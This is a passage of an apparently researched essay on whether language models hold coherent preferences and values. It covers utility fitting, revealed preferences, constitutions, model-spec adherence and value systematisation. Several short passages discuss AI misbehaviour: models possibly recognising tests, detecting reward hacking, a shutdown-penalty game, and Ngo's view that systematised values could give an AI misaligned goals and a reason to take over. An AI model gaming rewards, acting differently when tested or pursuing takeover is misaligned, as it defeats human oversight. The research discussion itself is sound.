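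Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states as means to others. In 20 small scenarios, each of two starting states led to a good or a bad ending with realistic probabilities. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities for the starting states resembled a value function based on the endings. The resemblance disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, so it seems to depend on what the models know about cause and effect.

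All these tests use the same forced choices. In another experiment, the models answered open questions in their own words, such as which painting in a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is far better than chance when there are many paintings to choose from. The utilities therefore predict answers in a different format, but the model is still only stating which outcome it would choose.

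### Making an outcome a little better

The fitting procedure doesn't connect an outcome's utility with its content. If a list contained a poor generator and an excellent one, a model that consistently preferred the poor one would score just as well. To predict choices about new outcomes, an observer needs the preferences to follow the features that make outcomes better or worse.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They had a language model write six variants of each outcome, three less desirable and three more desirable, changing one feature at a time. With the original, the variants form a ladder of seven tiers. After checks by people and another language model, 100 ladders remained.

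They then compared every tier with the same 30 outcomes from outside the ladder, again 20 times each. Each pairing of a ladder with an outside outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one tier to the next. This is because a model that prefers A to B, and an improved version A+ to A, should also prefer A+ to B. If it chose B over A+, its preferences would form a cycle.

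Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without *reasoning*, the text a model can write to work through a question before it answers. The table shows the share of each model's curves that passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
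| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 picked the better of two tiers from the same ladder 99% of the time, so the failures are not due to models failing to distinguish better tiers from worse ones. But an improvement does not always affect its choice between the improved outcome and something else.

Some of these failures may be small. A curve has six steps and fails if it falls at any of them. If falls were independent and equally likely at each step, a pass rate of 58.6% would mean that about 8.5% of steps went down, and 41.3% would mean about 14%. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts choices from the tier and the outside outcome. Given one held-out trial in which the language model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't, the fitted model ranked them correctly 91.8% of the time on average. When they shuffled the tier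 labels, this fell to 66.4%. "Prefers more of the good feature" is therefore a useful approximation, though it fails to predict some choices.

A win rate that falls as an outcome improves can still fit a Thurstone utility. Suppose A and B have average utilities of 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.5 each, so A beats B 84% of the time. If A+, an improved version of A, has a higher average of 1.2 but a variance of 1.5, it beats B only 80% of the time. Higher variance can't explain a fall from above 50% to below it, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

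The test is too lenient in another way, because flat curves pass. A model can therefore do well by ignoring the feature that changes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate of the 16 configurations Ajayi and colleagues tried, but the smallest share of curves with a statistically reliable trend (58.0%). At the other extreme, only 10.1% of the curves passed for a version of GLM-4.5 without any training as an assistant, but 87.4% had a reliable trend. Flat curves provide no evidence that a model's preferences follow the feature, though they need not be a fault, since any generator, however poor, may be preferable to a war.

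### Why a good fit can coexist with these failures

A model can have very few cycles overall and still often fail on ladders, because the two tests sample different choices. Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list usually differ a lot in utility, so small inconsistencies don't affect their order. Neighbouring tiers of a ladder differ only slightly, so inconsistencies are most likely to show there.

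Suppose a model adds a random error of up to 5 points, in either direction, to each outcome's utility in each comparison. If utilities range from 0 to 100, the error can reverse a choice only when two outcomes are less than 10 points apart. Most random pairs are further apart than that, so a utility function would predict most held-out choices correctly. But on a ladder whose tiers are 2 points apart, the same error could easily make tier 5 lose to an outside outcome that tier 4 had beaten.

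The scores also measure different things. Held-out accuracy is the share of pairs the fitted function predicts correctly, whereas a ladder curve passes only if every step goes in the right direction. A function that predicts 92% of choices correctly may still have its errors concentrated among the close choices, which matter for predicting the effect of a small change.

Ajayi and colleagues found that results did not improve steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed on 60.0% of curves. They point out that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Without reasoning, models passed on 68% of curves about life and species and 38% of those about personal freedom, but this comparison is less secure because the averages come from only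 four and three ladders, respectively.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Economists distinguish *stated preferences* from *revealed preferences*, which they infer from choices with consequences. When a model says that it would rather receive a mug than $5,000, the preference is only stated, because the model receives neither. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices between tasks and required them to begin the chosen task immediately.

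In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same kind of task, one twice as long as the other. When tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, and creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, required the same length of output, models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious tasks. In a second experiment, they chose which of two questions to answer, and most of the questions were real ones from Quora. In a third, they chose between professional tasks from a set called GDPval. Wang and colleagues cut off the answers in this experiment after 300 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), but the models did not know this when they chose.

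The models had strong and often similar preferences. They tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, this feature lowered a question's rating by about 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so a model would pick a question without the feature over one with it about 86% of the time. Nearly every model's favourite category was "leisure" questions. Wang and colleagues produced these by letting models write about anything and having a language model devise questions to fit the results. People wrote the other questions, so models may have preferred the leisure questions partly for their style. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that features correlated with their labels could be driving the choices.

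On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the share of cycles. *Position bias*, a tendency to favour the option listed first or second, may explain part of this. The bias was very large in some models. For Llama 3.3 70B on GDPval, listing a task first multiplied the odds of choosing it by 257. A model this biased will produce cycles even if it has no settled opinion about the tasks.

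Without the most biased models, the Quora correlation weakened to −0.60, and the corresponding rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On GDPval, the remaining correlation of −0.25 was not significant either. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because cycles caused by position bias are still incoherent. That is reasonable for testing whether a model's choices fit one utility function over tasks, but the much weaker filtered results are better evidence on whether capable models have better-ordered preferences among the tasks themselves.

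Their finding need not conflict with Ajayi and colleagues' failure to find a rise with size. Wang and colleagues compared models across a wide range of capability, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the clearest evidence against a rise comes from three recent models in one family. A correlation of −0.67 accounts for about 45% of the variation between models, so many exceptions are possible. Each triple of questions also came from three different categories, so the options were usually far apart, unlike neighbouring tiers. Both studies suggest that reasoning helps. On Quora questions, the average position bias was 94 Elo points in models that could reason and 230 in those that couldn't, enough to make an otherwise indifferent model choose its favoured position about 63% and 79% of the time, respectively.

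Wang and colleagues report that Yamin and colleagues (2026) also studied revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence. Wang and colleagues also describe a different design from *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), in which a model plays a game for points but receives a penalty, such as being shut down, if it earns the maximum. Varying the points and the penalty could show how many points a model gives up to avoid a given penalty, which can't be determined from the order of its preferences alone.

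It is still unclear how much is at stake for a model that has to do the work it chooses. A person who picks the longer list of temperatures has to spend more time working. A language model's choice changes the text it then produces, but the experiments are partly meant to test whether the model gains or loses anything by this.

### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

If a fitted utility describes something a model is trying to bring about, the model should work better when good work leads to a high-utility outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities for four kinds of outcome: policy proposals, saving the lives of people of a given religion, saving the lives of people of a given nationality, and saving the lives of animals of a given species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices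 on average, and at least 88.9% for each model on each kind of outcome.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which piece was better, without seeing the outcomes.

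Across 8,400 comparisons, work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A larger gap in utility didn't improve the work either, and offering to save 1,000 human lives produced no better work than mentioning no outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks to check whether anything could change the quality of the work:

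| Comparison | How often the former won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Exhortation to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Exhortation worked reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could detect better work and the models could produce it. Exhortation also made incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

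### What the null result shows

The narrow confidence interval makes a large average effect unlikely in these tasks. If preferred outcomes do improve the work, the average win rate is probably no higher than about 54%, compared with 77% for exhortation. This doesn't rule out a larger effect for a particular model on a particular task, because each combination had far fewer comparisons.

The models had room to improve their work for high-utility outcomes but didn't use it. Zhou and Ackerman tested this because even the low-ranked outcomes usually involved saving lives, so the models might already have been doing their best for both. They compared work for high-utility outcomes with work from the standard prompt, which exhortation had improved on, and the high-utility work won only 48.6% of the time. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

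The models might not have believed that the sponsor would fund the outcome. A maximiser would then have no reason to work harder, however much it wanted the outcome. The models did take some notice of what the sponsor would fund, because they produced worse work when the outcome was harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman had removed the refusals. But this could come from a trained rule against helping with anything harmful, which could apply whether or not the model expected the outcome to happen.

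Exhortation is also an imperfect comparison because it may tell a model what kind of text to write, with longer arguments and rarer words, without giving it more reason to write well. The experiment shows that such instructions can improve the work, but not that the models are holding back effort they would use for a sufficiently attractive reward.

People's preferences don't always affect the quality of their work either. A translator may care a great deal which charity a sponsor supports and still translate equally well whichever one it is, because she has a separate commitment to good work. Her preferences would show if she had to choose the charity. A forager can pick strawberries over raspberries every time without walking any faster towards them.

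There is some evidence of this pattern in language models. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Together with the museum experiment, this suggests that fitted utilities are better at predicting which option a model will select or recommend than how well it will perform a task.

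Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences revealed by forced choices don't act as incentives, and that undesirable preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Their experiment supports the first claim for writing tasks with a promised reward. The second claim depends on where a model is used, because a consistent bias in how it allocates money or recommends policies could do harm even if it never tries harder for the outcomes it prefers. They didn't test the most capable models of the time because of the cost.

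### Which strength of reduction each result bears on

| Evidence | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few cycles in stated choices (Mazeika and colleagues; Autenrieth) | Descriptive | One utility function nearly fits a fixed set of outcomes |
| Few cycles in choices of task (Wang and colleagues) | Descriptive | The fit improves with capability, but partly because position bias declines |
| Held-out pairs (Mazeika and colleagues; Zhou and Ackerman) | Predictive | Successful for new pairs of familiar outcomes |
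| Better and worse versions of an outcome (Ajayi and colleagues) | Predictive | The general direction is usually right, but close choices often go wrong |
| Preferred outcomes as rewards (Zhou and Ackerman) | Predictive, and indirectly mechanistic | No detectable effect on the quality of written work |

There is less direct evidence about mechanism. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it processed a description of that outcome. For the smallest of three Llama models, the probe predicted the model's choices little better than chance. In larger models, the probe's accuracy approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. Large models therefore seem to contain information about how they will rank an outcome. But Luo and colleagues found that a model can represent which option is better and still choose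 another.

Mazeika and colleagues also changed the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B by training it further to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens. The model's agreement with the assembly on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open questions, the share of answers that matched the model's highest utility fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. If those answers had stayed the same while the utilities changed, we might expect a larger fall, so the same preferences may influence both. But the model already agreed with the assembly on most questions, and the training could have altered many parts of the network at once.

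A stronger test would combine the probe with the incentive experiment. Researchers could raise the internal signal for one outcome, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the model chose that outcome more often, recommended it to users and did better work to obtain it. A change in only the forced choices would show only that the signal drives answers to a questionnaire, but if all three changed, there would be a good case that the model has a value in the mechanistic sense.

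## Can written principles stand in for what a language model has learned?

A utility function fitted to a language model's choices assigns numbers only to a fixed list of outcomes. A written principle, such as "prefer the more truthful reply", applies to any situation its reader understands, so it might predict behaviour that nobody has tested. Researchers have tried to extract such principles from records of choices, and AI companies have tried to produce behaviour that fits principles they wrote themselves. In both cases, someone or something has to interpret the words, usually another language model.

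### Compressing judgements into principles

Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons, in which a judge sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. The record contains the choices but not the reasons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles, or *constitution*, that lets a language model reproduce the choices. If *M*(*c*) stands for the choices that model *M* makes when it reads constitution *c*, they want

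the *c* that maximises agreement between *M*(*c*) and the original choices,

with no more than a set number of principles in *c*.

Their algorithm has five steps. A language model takes one comparison at a time and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar proposals and keeps one at random from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, voting for the first reply, the second reply or neither. Finally, the algorithm drops principles that rarely apply or that hinder the reconstruction, and keeps those whose correct votes most outnumber their incorrect ones.

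To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues give it to a model along with comparisons not used to extract it. This test is uninformative if the model would have made the same choices without the constitution. On human judgements from the AlpacaEval data set, GPT-4o agreed with the judges about as often without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every judgement, so that the reply judged worse counted as the better one. They extracted constitutions from 65 reversed comparisons and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed judgements 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% of the time with one. With 324 comparisons for extraction and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%.

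The principles gave GPT-4o information about the reversed judgements. But a model that agrees with 27% of these judgements could reach 73% by always picking the reply it would normally reject. A constitution could consist of that instruction alone and contain nothing about what makes a reply good. The model reading it would rely entirely on what it had already learned about that. The choice of model matters for longer constitutions too. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance on the reversed judgements with the constitutions that GPT-4o had used successfully.

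Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a few principles can't capture everything behind the judgements, that several constitutions may fit equally well, and that the judges may not have used any of the principles the algorithm finds. On AlpacaEval, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to 12% of comparisons and matched the judges' preference in 73% of those. The judges may like lists, or they may like well-organised replies, which often contain lists. If lists and good organisation usually go together, we can't distinguish these explanations from the judgements alone.

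### Combining the principles

A list of principles doesn't determine what to do when they conflict. Suppose a constitution's three principles are that replies should be accurate, polite and short, and a reader has to choose between an accurate reply that is long and blunt and an inaccurate one that is short and polite. A reader who counts how many principles each reply satisfies will choose the inaccurate one, while a reader who puts accuracy first will choose the accurate one.

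Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the method of applying a constitution matters, using six language models and three sets of human judgements. They applied each constitution both by majority vote among its principles and by having a language model read the whole list and decide. The two methods picked the same reply in only 73.4% of comparisons. On new comparisons, the language model matched the human judges 64.5% of the time and the majority vote matched them 60.7% of the time.

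Clifford and colleagues then improved the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting others using examples where they had failed. The two methods now agreed 78.4% of the time, and their accuracy was almost equal, at 65.5% for the language model and 64.6% for the majority vote. They suggest that the language model had been compensating for vague or missing principles with its own preferences, so some of its earlier accuracy came from those preferences rather than from the constitution.

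Models can disagree about which reply a single principle favours. When two different models both judged that a principle applied, they favoured the same reply about 73% of the time, compared with 80.5% when one model judged twice. Much of the disagreement is therefore noise, but some comes from differences in how the models interpret the words. Clifford and colleagues also found that different models extracted different principles from the same data, and that these sets of principles reconstructed the judgements about equally well.

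The constitution extracted from people's judgements predicts them with about 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so it is a modest predictive reduction of those judgements. Developers use such judgements to train models, so the constitution describes a model's training objective, but the model may have learned something else.

### Recovering a reward from a trained model

Inverse reinforcement learning can start from a trained model. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small language models with 70 million and 410 million adjustable numbers. They first trained the models with a known reward for less toxic text, so that they could compare the reward they recovered with the real one. They then searched for a reward that scored a model's non-toxic text from after this training above its toxic text from before it. Each candidate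 reward was a weighted sum of the numbers the network uses to represent a text internally.

The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also used them to train new models. For the smaller model, this lowered the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, slightly below the 6.7% reached with the original reward.

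In the larger model, both rewards reduced the probability of toxic output only slightly, from 23.7% to about 22%. Its behaviour therefore contained little evidence of the reward used to train it, yet the recovered reward classified sentences very accurately. Much of that accuracy may have come from the contrast between toxic and non-toxic text, which the researchers supplied. An auditor who doesn't know a model's objective has no such contrast. Joselowitz and colleagues advise choosing texts that capture the property of interest, but the auditor can do that only if she already suspects what the property is.

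Many rewards fitted equally well, as the theory of inverse reinforcement learning predicts. For the smaller model, some successful rewards mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength because developers can choose the reward that suits their purpose. It is a drawback for anyone trying to find out which values a particular model has.

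Several later projects try to reduce the ambiguity or at least measure it. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on pairs of texts that a recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, because these are the most informative. *IR³* (2026) recovers the reward as a separate network and looks inside it for signs of *reward hacking*, getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A computer can maximise any of these recovered rewards, but a person still has to work out what they favour. Principles written in prose are easy for a person to read, but the reader can't be sure how a model will apply them.

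### How a document becomes a training signal

Anthropic and OpenAI start from written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave.

A document can't change a network's weights by itself. In *constitutional AI*, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model is given a request, two replies and a principle, and picks the reply that fits the principle better. Developers use many such judgements to train a second network to score replies, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model in training receives only the scores, which depend on how another model applied the principle. Developers can also train a model on the document itself, or train it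 to reason about the relevant rules before it answers.

A model's trained behaviour can differ from its written principles. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should publish such documents and report how closely their models adhere to them.

### Where the text is silent or contradictory

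Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for weaknesses in these documents by having language models write requests that set two values against each other. The researchers drew the pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in ordinary use. In one example, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

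Twelve models answered the requests, and a language model scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each of the two values. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the 300,000 varied requests. Three judge models then read OpenAI's whole Model Spec and decided whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with it. The table shows the majority verdicts on two samples of 1,000 requests, counting ambiguous replies as failures.

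| | Random requests | Requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All five models complied | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| All five models failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

All five models failed together more often when their replies varied more, even though more varied replies should make it more likely that at least one complies. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspected that some requests had no clearly compliant answer. They also examined individual cases, because harder requests could produce the same pattern. In some cases, the Model Spec required models both to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid giving them risky information, so a model broke one of these principles whether it helped or refused a user who might be a researcher.

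In other cases, the document allowed very different replies. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. The judges found every reply compliant, though some suggested safer ways for the user to protect himself and others offered no alternatives.

The judges also often disagreed. Each pair gave the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One disputed reply offered a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had requested. OpenAI's o3 rated it acceptable because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the rules on factual accuracy because it left out established theories. A longer document might settle this case, but each added sentence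 would also need interpretation.

### How closely models follow their documents

Newer models do better on tests of adherence to written principles. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports that violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Violations of OpenAI's Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The gains may come from training on the documents, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they are being tested, and outsiders can't tell which.

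The companies also run their own tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set that OpenAI published in March 2026. *Constitutional Adherence*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview beat three earlier models on 8 of 15 dimensions of adherence and matched the best of them on the other 7.

Testing other companies' models on a company's document helps show whether the document specifically influences that company's own models. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, did this with both documents. They turned each rule into four requests, ranging from a plain question to an attempt to make the model break the rule. GPT-4o failed 58 of 160 requests (36.2%) on the strictest rules in its own company's document, while Claude Sonnet failed 3 of 87 and Claude Haiku failed none of 88 on the strictest rules in theirs.

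This comparison is unfair to GPT-4o, because the Model Spec seems harder to follow. Three models from other companies scored 8.1, 8.4 and 12.3 points higher on Anthropic's constitution than on the Model Spec, an average of 9.6. Claude Haiku scored 13.4 points higher on the constitution, so its advantage on its own document was 13.4 − 9.6 = 3.8 points. By the same calculation, Sonnet had an advantage of 2.5 points and GPT-4o a disadvantage of 2.7. None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o is also sixteen months older than the version of the Model Spec in the test. GPT-5.5, which is newer than that version, did better than GPT-4o but still broke its strictest rules more often than the two Claude models.

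The documents may still have an effect despite these results. The two companies want many of the same things, so training on one document could improve adherence to both. But a model can comply with a text for unrelated reasons, so a low violation rate doesn't show that the text explains the behaviour.

Violation rates depend on how they are measured. GPT-4o's violation rate on the Model Spec was 11.7% in one study and 36.2% on the strictest rules in the other. When Rhodes and Singer rescored a sample of replies with three judge models, GPT-4o's rate on those rules ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%, although the judges ranked the models in almost the same order.

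A model can also follow a written principle perfectly without that principle helping us much to predict its replies. Almost any reply to a question about train times complies with a rule against insulting the user, so knowing that the model always follows that rule hardly helps us predict what it will say. A document can replace a list of learned rules as a predictor only where it rules out most of the possible replies, and the self-defence example shows how much it may leave undecided.

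### Asking a model for its reasons

Another way to get written principles is to ask the model what matters to it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared such answers with the priorities they inferred from the model's choices. They used four families of fairly small models, each with and without reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on each of four attributes, and neither was better on all of them. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most to their choice.

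For each model, Freedman and Toni fitted a weight *β* to each attribute. If *d* is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on an attribute, the fitted probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *β*₀ + Σ *βd*

and *β*₀ allows for a general tendency to choose A or B.

Suppose *β*₀ is 0 and a model's weights are 2 for efficacy, 1.5 for safety and 0.5 for ease of use. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and on ease of use, and drug B is two levels better on safety. Then *s* = 2 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the model should choose A about 38% of the time. The predicted choice is B, and safety is the *driver*, the attribute that contributes most to that choice.

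The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches come from the method. In the 19.6% of cases where the weights predicted the wrong option, the driver was an attribute favouring the option the model had rejected, so a sensible reason for the model's actual choice could not match it. These cases could account for up to half of the mismatches.

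In some further tests, Freedman and Toni avoided this problem by using the actual choice to identify which attribute drove it. Models then named a different attribute in 42% of cases in the quarter where the two largest contributions were closest, and in 11% of cases in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Models therefore tended to name the right attribute when one clearly mattered most.

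Some of the remaining mismatches mattered. In 314 cases where the model's stated reason differed from the attribute that drove its choice, removing the information about the driving attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it 36% of the time. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models act as if they had local priorities but can only partly report them. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the gap may differ in ordinary use, but a model's statement of its principles needs to be checked against its choices.

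### Laws need interpretation too

"Prefer ripe berries" could be a correct summary of a forager's behaviour, but only a reader who can recognise ripeness can use it. If the forager judges ripeness by a mixture of colour, smell and softness that nobody has managed to describe, the principle omits most of what the forager has learned. "Be honest" and "avoid harm" also express only part of a value, because the rest is in what the reader has learned about applying them.

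Training can improve this reading ability separately from any particular principle. In *Reflect* (2026), models answered with a constitution in their instructions, then checked and revised their answers against it. On one set of requests, this lowered a Claude model's violation rate from 47.3% to 13.3%, although the constitution stayed the same. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in all five models tested, training reduced violations of principles that the training had left out. It can't have taught the models the content of those principles, so it must have improved how they apply principles in general.

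One reply to this difficulty is that laws and professional codes depend on their readers too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but people can argue about bicycles and toy cars. The rule still has content because most cases are clear. By this standard, principles for language models don't have to determine every answer to be useful.

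The comparison with law also suggests how to improve written principles. Courts publish their reasons, and later courts follow earlier decisions, so more of a law's interpretation becomes explicit over time. Developers can do something similar by adding decided examples to their documents. Zhang and colleagues recommend using disagreements between judge models to find the passages that need examples.

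Court judges, however, don't usually judge their own conduct. When language models interpret the principles, train other models and grade the results, they may share the same misreading, and nobody will notice if they all agree. Laws also have a more limited purpose. You might learn from a complete criminal code what a law-abiding neighbour won't do, but not whether she prefers gardening to chess. The legal comparison therefore supports using written principles to limit what a model does more than it supports using them to fully describe what the model values.

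Researchers can measure how much of what a model has learned is in a document of written principles. They could ask several people and differently trained models to predict the model's replies to new requests, first without the document and then with it. The document would contain much of what the model had learned if it greatly improved everyone's predictions. If only the model itself could apply the document correctly, most of that content would still be in the model.

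## Would a reflective agent turn its heuristics into explicit values?

An agent that can reason about itself might replace its heuristics with values it has inferred from them. A man who notices that he never takes the last biscuit and hates it when people jump queues may decide that he cares about fairness, and start applying fairness to situations his habits never covered. If every sufficiently reflective agent did this, an agent whose heuristics can't be reduced to explicit values today could still come to act on explicit values later. Some AI researchers expect this to happen, partly because they have a model of how it could happen and partly because they think inconsistent preferences harm the agents that have them.

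### Inferring goals from habits

In *Value Formation* (2022), the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis models an agent that starts with shallow heuristics and a world model, a network of causes and effects. Each heuristic links some part of the world model to a recommended action, such as "if there is a hawk's shadow, go to cover". Together, the heuristics do much better than chance, but the environment is too complicated for them to be enough, so training or evolution adds a general planner. Given the world model and a target, such as "no hawk within 50 metres", the planner finds the actions that should bring the world closest to that target.

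The planner needs a target. Ruthenis gives two reasons to doubt that the agent will acquire the objective that shaped it as that target. First, the agent may have no concept of that objective, as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. Second, the agent's heuristics contain knowledge that its world model lacks. For example, a forager may hide when the grass rustles without knowing that rustling can mean a predator. If the forager began to plan from their world model alone, they would lose that habit and do worse at first. Training and evolution favour small changes that help immediately, so Ruthenis thinks they would never make that switch.

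Instead, the heuristics supply the first targets. The urge to get away from rustling grass becomes the target "be far from the rustling", and the planner finds a route. The agent does better if it can work out what its urges achieve. It can record when each one arises, imagine other situations to see which urges they provoke, and look for something in the world that the resulting actions keep steady. A forager that does this might conclude that its night-time urges protect it from ambush. With "avoid ambush" as an explicit target, it can think of precautions that none of its urges would prompt, such as not sleeping beside a noisy waterfall.

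The agent can then treat these inferred goals as clues to more general ones, a process Ruthenis calls *value compilation*. Suppose a forager habitually eats about 6 berries and 3 nuts a day. If a berry provides 10 units of energy and a nut 20, the forager may conclude that the purpose of both habits is to keep its intake near 120 units. Ruthenis argues that it then stops caring about berries and nuts for their own sake, so if the nuts run out, it is content to eat 12 berries. His own example is a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows. The man decides that he really values high status, and would happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

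The result can depend on the order in which the agent combines its goals. Ruthenis imagines someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, but has an equally strong urge to flee from real ones. While living in a country with few spiders, this person concludes that he likes them. When he moves somewhere with many, he may decide that he likes them from a distance. If he had met real spiders from the start, he might have concluded that they are interesting but too unpleasant to like. To predict which values he will end up with, we would therefore need to know what he will experience and when, even if we had a complete list of his heuristics.

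Ruthenis suspects that order matters less for an AI whose weights stay fixed after training, because it would still have its original heuristics and could undo a bad summary and start again. But some heuristics may interfere with the process, as when a believer refuses to consider that spirits might not exist. Such heuristics would influence the final values more than their effect on ordinary behaviour suggests. Even if the process goes smoothly, Ruthenis expects the resulting values to differ from the objective that shaped the agent, so the process would at most reduce the heuristics to the agent's own values.

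### Simpler and broader values

In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, describes a similar process in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. He thinks this is the most plausible way for very capable AI to acquire broad, misaligned goals that give it a reason to take over.

Science and ethics offer parallels. Physicists who accepted relativity kept Newton's laws but came to see them as an approximation for speeds far below that of light. Similarly, utilitarians value honesty and keeping promises because they usually promote welfare.

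The parallel is weaker than it looks, because observations can show that a broader scientific theory is better. Relativity explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's laws had left unexplained. If a broad moral principle recommends killing one patient to save five, no measurement can settle whether the agent should give up the principle or its horror at the killing. The agent would always keep the simpler value only if it preferred simplicity, and it might not.

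Humans are the most reflective agents we know, and few of them have reduced their values to one principle. Ngo thinks that people should neither fully systematise their values nor fully conserve them, and that working out how much to systematise would take a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet. One reader asked him why a conflict between two values needs fixing, when people usually go with whichever feels stronger at the time. Another suspected that the urge to systematise is strongest in modern, educated Westerners, who may have picked up the habit from science.

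*Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value is not one piece of brain tissue, one concept or one plan. For example, someone who meets a friend after many years may feel a warmth that soon fades, without returning to their old ways of being together. The friendship also consisted of habits and expectations that the feeling alone doesn't restore. *Ah Motiva 2* claims only that human minds don't currently separate their values from the rest of their thinking, and leaves open whether a more coherent mind would.

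Reasoning made most language models' choices more consistent in the test with better and worse versions of an outcome. But inferring a goal from one's habits and adopting it takes much more than making fewer mistakes in comparisons.

### Would the planner take over?

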